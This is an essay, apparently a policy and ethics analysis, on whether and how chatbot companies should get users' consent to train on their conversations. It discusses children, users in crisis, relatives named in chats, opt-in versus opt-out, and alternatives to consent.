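King and colleagues found that the six companies treated minors differently as of May 2025. Anthropic barred under-18s but didn't verify anyone's age at sign-up. Microsoft admitted minors and said it didn't train on the chats of signed-in users under 18. Google trained on the chats of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opted in. Meta and OpenAI admitted teenagers from age 13 and didn't say whether they trained on those teenagers' chats, so King and colleagues infer that both probably did by default. They infer the same about Amazon, although they describe it as admitting 13-year-olds in their text but not in their table.

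Silence is weak evidence that OpenAI trains on teenagers' chats by default, but its later parental controls support that inference. Since September 2025, a parent who links an account to a teenager's has been able to turn off training on the teenager's chats, an option that would make little sense if training were already off.

Google's opt-in is the better default, but it leaves the decision to a 13-year-old. The GDPR lets each country set the age, between 13 and 16, at which children can consent to online services by themselves, so King and colleagues oversimplify when they object that children can't legally consent to training. Still, few 13-year-olds could weigh what a company might do with their chats in five years.

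All these rules depend on knowing who is a child, and asking for a birth date protects only children who give the right one. Better checks require more data about every user. In February 2026, the FTC made such checks easier by saying it wouldn't enforce its children's privacy rule against general-audience services that collect personal information solely to determine a user's age, according to the National Law Review. The FTC could still enforce the rule against a company that also trained on that information.

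### What the children's privacy rule covers

Suppose Tomas's 11-year-old daughter, Lena, asks a chatbot why her father has blood taken every few weeks and why she mustn't tell her grandparents. Taking blood regularly is the usual treatment for haemochromatosis.

The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) covers services directed at children under 13, and other services that actually know they are collecting a child's data. Both must notify a parent and get verifiable consent before they collect, use or disclose the child's personal information. Under a 2025 amendment, which companies have had to follow since April 2026, they also need separate parental consent to disclose the data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC says disclosing data to train AI isn't integral, so it requires the separate consent.

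The amendment is narrower than it sounds. Akin Gump's *New COPPA Obligations for AI Technologies Collecting Data from Children* (2025) points out that the sentence about AI is in the FTC's commentary on the rule. More importantly, the company that runs the service doesn't count as a "third party". If Lena talks to a toy whose maker sends her words to an AI developer, the developer can use them to answer her, but the toy maker needs a parent's separate consent before it shares them for training. If she uses the AI developer's own chatbot, the developer can train on her question without disclosing it to anyone, so although it still needs a parent's general consent to use her data, the amendment doesn't give Tomas a separate choice about training. The amendment also doesn't protect a 13-year-old, or a younger child whose age the company doesn't know.

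Where the separate consent applies, its rules are much stricter than any for adults. The parent must take a distinct action to agree, so a switch that is on by default doesn't count, and the service can't turn the child away if the parent refuses. The company must also make reasonably sure that the person agreeing is a parent. Approved methods include a quiz too hard for a 12-year-old and matching the parent's face to a photo ID.

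A parent's permission is still an imperfect substitute for the child's. The rule lets parents review what a service has collected from their child, which could expose a child who has asked about trouble at home. US research regulations usually require both a parent's permission and the agreement of any child old enough to give it. A chatbot company could require both too. King and colleagues recommend that no company train on children's data by default. The case for opt-in is stronger for children than for adults, because a company can't defend training by default on the grounds that a competent person could have refused.

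### Adults in crisis

Adults can usually make their own decisions even when they are upset. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person lacks capacity for a particular decision if an impairment of the mind stops them from understanding, remembering or weighing the relevant information, or from communicating a choice. Someone upset about a breakup can probably do all of this, but someone in a manic or psychotic episode may not be able to.

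Such users are a small share of the total, but there are many of them. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These users may also be alone when they talk to the chatbot. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot and found that questions about emotional wellbeing rose in the evening and at night, when most clinics are closed.

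A decision someone made when well still holds during a crisis. Patients can decide in advance how doctors should treat them if they lose capacity, and a user who had thought about it could likewise permit training on the conversations she has in a crisis. Few users who leave the training setting on have thought about it. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), 13 of 21 people who used general chatbots for mental health support worried that their chats would reach employers, insurers or other outsiders. The sample is small and the worry isn't specifically about training, but these people didn't regard the chats as ordinary data.

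OpenAI's and Anthropic's rule on ratings is hardest to defend when a user is in crisis. A user might opt out of training while she is well, then press thumbs up months later, during a suicidal crisis, because the chatbot has been kind. Under the rule, that rating overrides the opt-out she chose with a clear head.

Training on these chats could teach a later model to respond better to the next person in danger. That benefit is a reason to ask the user again after the crisis has passed, but it doesn't make the thumbs up a considered choice.

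### People mentioned in chats

Marta didn't obviously wrong Tomas by mentioning his illness. Doctors routinely ask patients about family history without getting the relatives' permission. Using his diagnosis to train a model is a separate matter, because he might accept Marta mentioning it but object to the training.

Nobody has a good estimate of how often chats contain details about other people. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) ran a detector of personal information on WildChat conversations and found some in over 70% of queries. But the detector didn't separate users' own details from other people's, or real names from those in invented stories, which are common in WildChat. The paper's examples are more informative. One user asking for a recommendation letter gave a student's mark, and another pasted in an email about the price a named person had accepted.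 Unlike WildChat's users, the student and the person in the email presumably hadn't agreed to share anything.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports personal data in 35% of conversations that users donated for research, and in more than half of those about job searches and drafting emails, where people often give names. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that one in seven conversations about symptoms or conditions was on behalf of somebody else, such as a child, parent or partner. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) analysed 15,555 health conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In Nigeria, 11% of women's health conversations were about a dependant, compared with 1% of men's, while in India the figure was 3% for both.

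The last two studies classified conversations by whose health the user was asking about. They would have counted Marta's chat as about her own health, so the share of conversations that reveal something about a relative's health is probably higher than they reported. A relative's details may also be stored after the chat ends. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found that ChatGPT had saved over 95% of its memory entries without the user explicitly asking.

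Medical research faced this problem in the late 1990s, when researchers at Virginia Commonwealth University sent an adult twin a questionnaire that included questions about her father's health. Her father saw it and complained that the researchers were studying him without his consent. Federal regulators concluded that the university's ethics board should have considered whether he was a research subject too. They expected somebody to consider the father's interests, though they didn't say that every relative must sign a form. Nobody at a chatbot company has to consider Tomas's interests unless the law requires it.

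European law does give Tomas rights. The GDPR exempts Marta's private message but still applies to the company, which in principle must tell people when it obtains their data from someone else. It is excused if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and a company that knows Tomas only as "my brother" has little means of contacting him. He could object to the training, but he would first have to learn about the chat, probably from Marta.

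It makes more sense for a company to remove sensitive facts about people who might be identifiable, and to drop the chat if it can't, than to exclude every chat that mentions another person. Excluding them all would lose most emails and much of the advice people ask for. With the narrower rule, the company would remove Tomas's diagnosis but could keep a colleague's name in a lunch invitation.

### What a diagnosis reveals about relatives

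One person's genetic information can also reveal medical information about their relatives. In the most common form of haemochromatosis, people develop the disorder only if they inherit an altered copy of a gene from each parent, though many people with two altered copies never become seriously ill. Tomas's diagnosis therefore means that both his parents almost certainly carry an altered copy, and that Lena has inherited one. If the family is of northern European descent, it also raises Marta's chance of having two altered copies from roughly 1 in 250 to at least 1 in 4. One sentence in her chat gives medical information about five people, and at most one of them has agreed to training.

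DNA databases show how much one person's data can reveal about others. Yaniv Erlich and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2018 that a database covering only 2% of a population could link almost anyone in it to a third cousin or closer relative. The other 98% can't prevent this by keeping their own DNA private. Chats are much less precise than DNA, but users often say outright how they are related to the people they mention.

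### Inferences about people who never agreed

Training can also affect people whom no chat mentions. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum give a retail example in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2014). The US chain Target examined what customers on its baby shower registry bought, then looked for the same pattern among its other customers to find out who was likely to be pregnant. Staying off the registry didn't protect those other customers, who hadn't told Target anything. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", because the few who disclose make the choice for everybody else.

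A company can learn about a whole group of patients from a small fraction of them. Suppose 30% of people with haemochromatosis complain of sore knuckles. From 1,000 volunteers, a company could estimate that share to within about 3 percentage points ($1.96\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7 / 1000} \approx 0.028$), even if another 99,000 patients refused. A model trained on the volunteers' chats might then guess Tomas's condition when he asks about tiredness and sore hands, even if he has turned training off. That guess could get a patient treated years earlier, or an insurer could learn from it something the patient had chosen not to disclose.

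Differential privacy doesn't prevent this, because it limits only what one person's participation adds to the model. Cynthia Dwork, who helped develop the method, gives the example of a study showing that smoking causes cancer. An insurer may raise a smoker's premiums because of the study, but it would do so whether or not that smoker had taken part.

Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, argues that such effects on other people are the main purpose of collecting data, since technology companies mostly want to learn about populations rather than the person who supplied the data. In *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, Viljoen imagines giving Google perfect consent, perhaps even for a wage. Google could still use what it learned to profile and influence other people with the same traits. A better consent form wouldn't help those people because they don't sign it.

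Training also changes the chatbot for other users, for example if users' approval makes a later model more agreeable. Marta can't waive other users' claims against the company, just as she can't waive Tomas's. But it is harder to say whether those users have a claim to waive.

### Do effects on others need consent?

Most lawful acts affect people who haven't agreed to them. A new bakery takes customers from the old one, and a doctor treats one patient differently because of what she learned from another. The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), imagines four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice may change all their lives, but it doesn't follow that they should get a vote on it. If everyone affected by a model had to consent to its training, any one of hundreds of millions of people could stop it.

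On this view, the company must protect other people from harm but doesn't need their permission. US law takes this approach to some genetic information. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers and employers from using a person's genetic information, including illnesses in their family, against them. It protects Lena no matter who revealed the diagnosis. But it doesn't cover life insurance, so it wouldn't help with the insurer Marta was worried about.

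This is a good reply to anyone who would give everyone affected a veto, but it doesn't answer Tomas's complaint. Marta knew his diagnosis in confidence, and using it to build a product may wrong him even if nobody recognises him and he never suffers for it. He has a much stronger claim than a stranger with the same symptoms.

Barocas and Nissenbaum, who don't ask for a universal veto either, want privacy protection to work more like medicine, where experts and ethics boards decide whether a study is justified before anyone asks a patient to join. A chatbot company would have to defend a use of conversations to outsiders before asking users for permission, and the outsiders would reject some uses.

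Viljoen would go further and have institutions represent everyone with an interest in the data, which raises the question of who should sit on them. These institutions could block training that users had agreed to, or allow socially valuable training that some users opposed. Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot on conversations about loneliness so that people talk to it for longer. If nobody can show that the chatbot harms its users, the training would be allowed under the harm-based view. Under Viljoen's approach, the institutions would still have to consider whether the people affected want conversations used this way.

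The harm-based view is less demanding, but a company would still have to test whether training on users' approval makes a model's answers misleading, prevent uses such as selling guesses about illness to insurers, compensate those it injures, and show that it had done so. Its users' training settings couldn't serve as that evidence, because Marta can't know when she sets her switch what answers Tomas will get from a later model.

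## What would adequate consent look like?

Marta can't consent for Tomas or for the people who will use a later model, but she could still meaningfully consent to the use of her own words. Four tests cover most of what medicine, legal ethics and data protection law would require of that consent.

1. *She knows the material facts*, meaning those likely to affect her decision, such as that people may read her chats. She needn't know what a reward model is.
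2. *She had a real choice.* She can refuse and keep the chatbot on the same terms, and refusing takes no more effort than agreeing.
3. *She acted to express it.* Her action has to mean "yes, train on this" and nothing else, which rules out an "Accept" button that also covers the terms of service.
4. *She can change it with effect.* A later refusal covers every chat the company hasn't yet trained on, and a thumbs-up doesn't undo it.

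The table applies these tests to eight proposals, assuming that the company carries each one out honestly.

| Proposal | Knows the facts | Real choice | Acted | Can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer opt-out | Only if she reads the notice | Yes | No | Yes, if it covers old chats |
| Separate opt-in prompt | Yes, if the prompt is short and frank | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it covers old chats |
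| Choice by topic or purpose | Partly: she must know where the line runs | Yes | Yes, if off by default | Partly: the company can move the line |
| Donating single chats | Yes: she can see what is in the chat | Yes | Yes | Until training starts |
| Dynamic consent | Yes, until she tires of being asked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Payment or free credits | No better than before | Weaker if she needs the money | Yes | Yes, but she loses the payment |
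| Broad consent with an independent board | The range of uses only | Yes | Yes | For new uses |
| Data trust or union | Its staff do, and she may not | Yes, if she can leave | When she joins | Yes, and it can enforce her refusal |

### The proposals in practice

Research on health records shows how much participation can differ between opt-in and opt-out. De Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023), in *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, reviewed 15 studies in which researchers sought permission to reuse patients' records. In the 13 that used only opt-in, 84% of people agreed. In the one that used only opt-out, 96.8% stayed in. Another study tried both methods when seeking Australian parents' consent to link their children's vaccination and hospital records. Participation was 95.6% under opt-out and 21% under opt-in. Opt-in rates evidently vary widely, and much depends on who asks and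 how.

Choice by topic might suit Marta, who would happily share her spelling questions but not her blood test. OpenAI tried something similar in January 2026, when it opened a separate health space in ChatGPT and promised in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* not to train its foundation models on conversations there. But people with access to the space held more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). In July, OpenAI let the chatbot draw on connected medical records in any chat and promised not to train on chats that used them, whatever the user's training setting.

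That promise lasted less than four months. Under OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, the company still doesn't train on the connected records themselves, but it may now train on conversations that refer to them unless the user has turned training off. People don't divide their conversations into the categories used on a settings page, and a company can change which categories it trains on after people have relied on its promise. Neither version of the promise would have covered the photo that Marta uploaded in an ordinary chat.

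Letting users choose the purposes their data is used for is harder to enforce, because a model trained for one purpose can be used for many others. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* proposes applying artists' conditions when somebody uses the model. That might work for a request that names an artist, but a request to explain a ferritin result contains nothing that links it to Marta.

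Donating single chats avoids some of these problems. ShareLM, a browser plugin described in *MonitrLLM* (2026), lets people review their chatbot conversations and choose which to contribute to research. Marta would decide after finishing the chat, when she can see that Tomas is in it, which she couldn't have known at sign-up. But few people are likely to bother. OpenAI's temporary chat instead lets users keep a single conversation out of training, but they have to think of it before they start typing.

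Dynamic consent comes from medical research, where participants can see new uses of their data and adjust their permission over time. *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (Wildemann and Ambach, 2026) tested part of the idea on 205 people in Switzerland. Each asked a chatbot about upcoming public votes, then decided whether to donate the anonymised chat to train an open-source model. About half first had to specify in a dashboard what they would share, for which purposes, where it could be stored and for how long.

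91.7% agreed to donate, and the dashboard made no detectable difference to that rate. But 67.6% of those who used it limited their data to academic research, and 59.8% wanted it deleted once the research was done. The people without a dashboard probably wanted similar limits but had no way to state them. A chatbot company that got 90% agreement to a yes-or-no question could easily be collecting data from many people who would have ruled out commercial use.

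The Swiss figure is weak evidence of how many people would agree if a company asked. The project was academic and non-commercial, about half the participants came through the researchers' own networks and similar channels, and the donation was simulated. The researchers also asked people only once, so they didn't test whether people would keep adjusting their choices. Even with dynamic consent, Marta can't withdraw her chats from a model that has already learned from them, a problem that Pistilli and Trevelin discuss in *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025).

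Companies could also pay for the data. Since December 2024, OpenAI has offered free daily tokens to some organisations that use its API if they share their traffic. The offer covers up to 1 million tokens a day on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones (*Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*). OpenAI first planned to end it in April 2025 (*Good News! Extended*, 2025), but it was still running in late 2026. OpenAI hasn't published how many organisations accept.

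The tokens go to the developer, though, not the person who typed the words. If Marta used a health app built on OpenAI's models, its developer could share her questions and receive the tokens. OpenAI requires the developer to confirm that it has the necessary permissions and asks it not to share sensitive data, but doesn't ask Marta for permission.

Paying users directly raises a different problem, because a discount for sharing data means that people who refuse pay more. In 2024, the European Data Protection Board warned that consent usually isn't freely given when large platforms make people either pay or give up their data, according to Human Rights Research Center's *Consent and Data in Social Media*. The board called for a free version without the data use. Payment may also matter less than companies expect. Tran and colleagues asked ChatGPT users how willing they would be to give a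 chatbot access to their chat history in return for a subscription worth $200 a month. Their average willingness was 61 out of 100, about the same as when the reward was answers better tailored to them.

UK Biobank, which holds health data and samples from about 500,000 people, is the best working example of broad consent with oversight. Participants agreed to health research in general, a committee reviews researchers' applications for access, and participants can withdraw from future use. Roughly 5.5% of the approximately 9.2 million people invited joined. Joining required a clinic visit and a blood sample, far more than a chatbot company would ask. No large chatbot company has an independent board with the power to refuse a use of conversations.

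Trusts and unions go further by negotiating for the user. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA has agreed terms with two AI voice companies that let actors opt in or out and give them some say over how their voices are used. Pistilli and Trevelin doubt how far these terms will protect actors. Actors, though, have an employer to bargain with and can strike, while chatbot users would first have to organise.

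Whoever makes the choice for users also gains a lot of power. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) studied the signals that websites use to refuse AI training. On its Czech and Slovak lists, one dominant platform's default produced about three quarters of the opt-outs. Those site owners got protection without doing anything, but nobody can tell how many of them wanted it.

### A notice for Marta

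A notice that met the four tests could be short. Marta would need to see something like this before her first chat.

> **May we train future AI models on your chats?**
>
> Training helps us build better models. It won't improve the answers you get today.
>
> If you say yes, our staff and contractors may read some of your chats. We remove names, but someone who knows you could still recognise you. A model could also repeat something you wrote.
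>
> Your reactions will affect how later models talk to other people. They can make a model more flattering as well as more useful.
>
> We try to leave out chats about health unless you add them yourself. Please don't add other people's secrets.
>
> You can change your mind at any time. We will then stop training on all your chats, including old ones, but we can't remove them from models we have already trained.
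>
> The chatbot works the same either way.
>
> **Yes, train on my chats** | **No, don't train on my chats**

The two buttons should be the same size, with neither preselected, and the screen should include no other decision. The company would also have to keep the notice's promises. OpenAI couldn't honestly show this notice today, because its opt-out doesn't cover old chats. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could honestly show it while rating a response lets the company train on that conversation even if the user has opted out.

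To find out whether users understood the notice, the company could ask a random sample of them three questions the day after they see it: whether a person might read their chats, whether the company can remove those chats from a trained model, and whether they lose anything by refusing. If many people got any one question wrong, the company would need to rewrite the notice. The survey would provide some of the evidence that Frischmann and Rajtmajer want from designers of consent screens, and the company wouldn't have to test every user.

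### The case against opt-in

Even with a good notice, the company would get less data if it required users to opt in. If chatbot users responded like the Australian parents, it would have less than a quarter as many participants as under opt-out. For common requests, that may hardly matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users. But if a disease affects one person in a million, only about 500 of 500 million users would have it, and about 105 of them would opt in.

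The people who agree may also be unrepresentative. In the opt-in studies that de Man and colleagues reviewed, they were more likely to be men and tended to have more education and higher incomes. In the Swiss trial, the odds of donating roughly halved with each older age group and rose by about half with each higher level of education. A model trained on volunteers' conversations could serve confident, educated people best.

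Safety could also suffer, since Anthropic gave better detection of harmful content as one reason for its 2025 change. Scammers won't volunteer their chats, but a company can treat abuse detection as a separate purpose that doesn't depend on consent, as Anthropic did with flagged chats even before 2025. False alarms are a harder problem. A classifier needs innocent examples from nurses to learn that a nurse's question about overdoses is innocent, and people whose questions look suspicious have the most reason to keep them private.

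Opt-in also requires showing users another prompt. Corren, in *Consent Burden*, argues that requests for consent burden people both when they decide and when they later try to assert their rights. The burden can extend beyond a single request. *Contextual Consent* (2026) draws on a randomised field experiment on a large service platform to argue that one consent decision affects the user's later ones. One question about training is easy to justify by itself, but the same is true of each app's question.

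Finally, people could free-ride. Marta's chats make almost no difference to the model she will use next year, and sharing them carries a small risk, so she could refuse even if she would rather live in a world where everybody shared. If everyone reasoned this way, nobody would share and everyone would get a worse model. This is a problem in theory, but people often contribute to things they could have for nothing. When the Swiss participants explained their decisions, common reasons included improving AI, supporting democracy and helping research. The term "free-riding" also fits paying subscribers poorly, because they already contribute money.

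The lost data and the bias are the more serious costs, and a company can do something about both.

### How far a company could repair the bias

Suppose a company wants to know how many of its users prefer plain explanations of lab results to technical ones. All the figures in this example are invented. Graduates make up 40% of users, and 30% of them prefer plain explanations. Among the other 60% of users, 80% do. The true share is therefore

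$$0.4 \times 0.30 + 0.6 \times 0.80 = 60\%$$

The company asks for opt-in, and 30% of graduates agree but only 10% of everyone else. Two thirds of the volunteers are now graduates. The non-graduates who volunteer are also more confident with technical material than those who don't, so only 65% of them prefer plain explanations. Among all volunteers, the share is

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.30 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.65 \approx 42\%$$

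If the company followed the majority of volunteers, it would train the model to give technical explanations, which most of its users don't want.

Reweighting is the cheapest repair. The company counts each non-graduate three times as heavily as each graduate, so that the two groups have their proper shares:

$$0.4 \times 0.30 + 0.6 \times 0.65 = 51\%$$

Weighting by education closes about half the gap. It would have closed all of it if the non-graduates who volunteered had been typical of non-graduates, but it can't correct for other differences between people who volunteered and people who didn't.

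A paid sample can. Say the company picks 2,000 non-graduates at random and offers them money for their chats. 1,600 accept, and 78% of these prefer plain explanations. Using that figure for non-graduates gives

$$0.4 \times 0.30 + 0.6 \times 0.78 \approx 59\%$$

The last point is missing because the 400 who turned down the money were a little different again.

| Source of the estimate | Users who prefer plain explanations |
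|---|---|
| All users (the true share) | 60% |
| Volunteers | 42% |
| Volunteers, reweighted by education | 51% |
| Reweighted, with a paid sample of non-graduates | 59% |

Such samples can be cheap. *Bowling with ChatGPT* paid 300 people $5 each for their ChatGPT conversations and received 138,231, at about a cent apiece. Participants heard about the risks and gave explicit consent. Because they had already written the chats, they couldn't have changed what they typed to suit the study. This is an advantage over studies such as *ThoughtTrace* (2026), which recruited people online to use a chatbot for about 20 minutes, with an ethics board's approval and a consent screen.

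Both repairs have drawbacks. To reweight by education, the company has to find out who has a degree, which means collecting more personal data. A paid sample works well for estimating averages but captures few rare cases. If 1 in 250 people has Tomas's disorder, a sample of 1,600 would include about six of them. To reach more, the company would have to seek out patients, perhaps through a patients' organisation, and explain why it wants their chats.

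### Anthropic's years without training by default

From Claude's public release in 2023 until the autumn of 2025, Anthropic told consumers that it wouldn't train on their chats by default. In that time it became a leading AI developer, competing with companies that did train on chats by default. So a company can build competitive models without training on most of its users' conversations.

This doesn't show that opt-in has no drawbacks. Anthropic could still use rated and flagged chats, and it never plainly asked all its users about training, so we can't tell from those years how many would have agreed. Its decision to change the policy is also some evidence against it. Anthropic risked annoying customers who had chosen it for its privacy, presumably because it expected the data to be worth that risk. Without a published comparison, outsiders can't tell whether it was right.

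The change may have more to do with competition than with opt-in itself. A company that limits itself while its rivals don't will worry about falling behind, even if the data helps only a little. A rule that applied to every company would remove much of that worry, though companies would still worry about developers in countries without the rule.

### Should something replace consent?

Solove thinks that improving the notice would not address the real problem and could make it worse. He argues in *Murky Consent* that opt-in emboldens companies, because a recorded "yes" looks like real permission even when the person only clicked it to dismiss the box. A company relying on an opt-out that nobody noticed at least has reason to be careful.

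He proposes instead that we admit most consent to data use is partly fictional and let it authorise very little. Companies that rely on such consent would have four duties.

- They must obtain consent appropriately, with stronger methods for greater risks.
- They must not thwart people's reasonable expectations.
- They must be loyal, putting people's interests before their own.
- They must avoid unreasonable risk, both to the person and to society.

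For Marta's spelling questions, an ordinary notice and an opt-out might be enough. Her blood test would need opt-in consent, perhaps with a warning that slowed her down. Using Tomas's diagnosis might be an unreasonable risk even if Marta agreed to it. Solove gives AI training as an example of a new use that a company might slip into its privacy notice. He says that if people wouldn't reasonably expect that use, their consent would be invalid under either opt-in or opt-out.

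A duty based on what people expect fits the different risks of different chats better than a single on/off setting does. But if every company trains by default for long enough, people will come to expect it, and the duty will protect them less. A duty of loyalty might be too strict. Training on Marta's chat doesn't help her, so a company that always had to put her interests first might never be able to do it. A regulator or court would have to decide how much the benefit to other people counts, and Marta's protection would depend on that decision.

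Bietti (2020) makes a more radical objection in *Consent as a Free Pass*, arguing that a click excuses platforms for practices no one could reasonably have chosen and makes users responsible for the results. She thinks consent can change what is permissible only if it concerns something a person can give up, doesn't significantly harm others, and isn't given under an objectionable imbalance of power. In her view, consent to platforms' terms fails these conditions, so better disclosure can't fix it.

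Tomas's diagnosis illustrates Bietti's concern about others. Her condition about power is harder to apply. She wrote mainly about platforms that make money from targeted advertising, while Marta can choose among several chatbots and pay for a subscription to one. If an imbalance of power alone invalidated consent, hardly anyone could validly agree to anything a large company offered, including a paid study with a frank notice and an ethics board. Bietti's remedies include cooperatives and trustees that could reduce the imbalance by bargaining for users.

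Lawmakers could also directly limit how conversation data is used. For example, a ban on selling guesses about people's illnesses would protect even people who never read a notice. Unlike a ban on training on health conversations, it would still let willing patients contribute theirs.

Technology can sometimes make permission unnecessary. Apple says that its Private Cloud Compute uses people's data only to answer their requests and doesn't let Apple see the content, according to Axios. If nobody can read or keep Marta's chat, she has nothing to consent to. But this also prevents companies from learning from her chat, and the protection ends if she forwards her request to an outside service such as ChatGPT. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a model, would let a company learn something from users' chats, but would make the model somewhat less capable.

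### The claim to refuse

All these alternatives protect Marta from bad uses of her words, but they don't necessarily let her refuse a good one. Suppose a loyal company with excellent filters trains on her chat, harms nobody and helps thousands of patients. She might still object that she wrote it to get help on a frightening evening, and that she should decide what happens to it. She would also be right to complain if a stranger carefully read her diary and never told anyone, even though it did her no harm.

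A distinction that Bietti borrows from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon supports this reply. Some choices matter because they get us what we want, and others matter because we make them ourselves, such as picking a present for one's mother. A well-run system of duties could give people better results than their own choices would and still take away the second kind of value.

A refusal also needs less information than an agreement. To agree responsibly, Marta has to know roughly what could go wrong, but to refuse, she only has to know that she doesn't want it. Problems such as unpredictable uses and unreadable policies therefore undermine a refusal much less than an agreement. *The Privacy Fallacy* argues that valid consent is generally unattainable in the information economy, but counts refusals as an exception. Solove likewise wants people to be able to revoke even murky consent.

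A user's right to refuse has limits. Users can't reasonably insist that a company never check their chats for fraud, and medical researchers sometimes study records without patients' consent under an ethics committee's waiver. But these exceptions need reasons that outsiders can examine. A slight improvement to the model is a weak reason to override a user's refusal, and a thumbs-up on a response doesn't justify it at all.

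### Which proposals fit together

Several of the proposals work better together. A company could ask one plain question at sign-up, keep health chats out of training unless the user donates them individually, and pay random samples of users to correct the bias. An independent board could approve the purposes, and the duties of loyalty and care could apply to everyone's data, including data from people who said yes. Users would face few prompts, and a person who misunderstood the notice would still have some protection.

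Other combinations involve tradeoffs. Asking again for every new use keeps consent up to date but wears people out, so a company would have to save new requests for changes that matter, such as a companion chatbot trained on old conversations. Withdrawal conflicts with thorough de-identification, since a company can't remove a chat it can no longer trace. A system like Apple's, in which the company can't see the chats, rules out donation unless the user sends a copy, and makes it harder to detect abuse.

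Payment fits badly with Solove's approach, since he worries that a company that has bought data will feel entitled to use it more aggressively. A union of users gets its bargaining power from being able to withhold everyone's chats at once, and the company could weaken it by offering members free credits to share anyway. The union could prevent this by binding members to a collective decision, but if most voted to allow training, Marta would lose her right to refuse unless she could leave the union without losing the chatbot.
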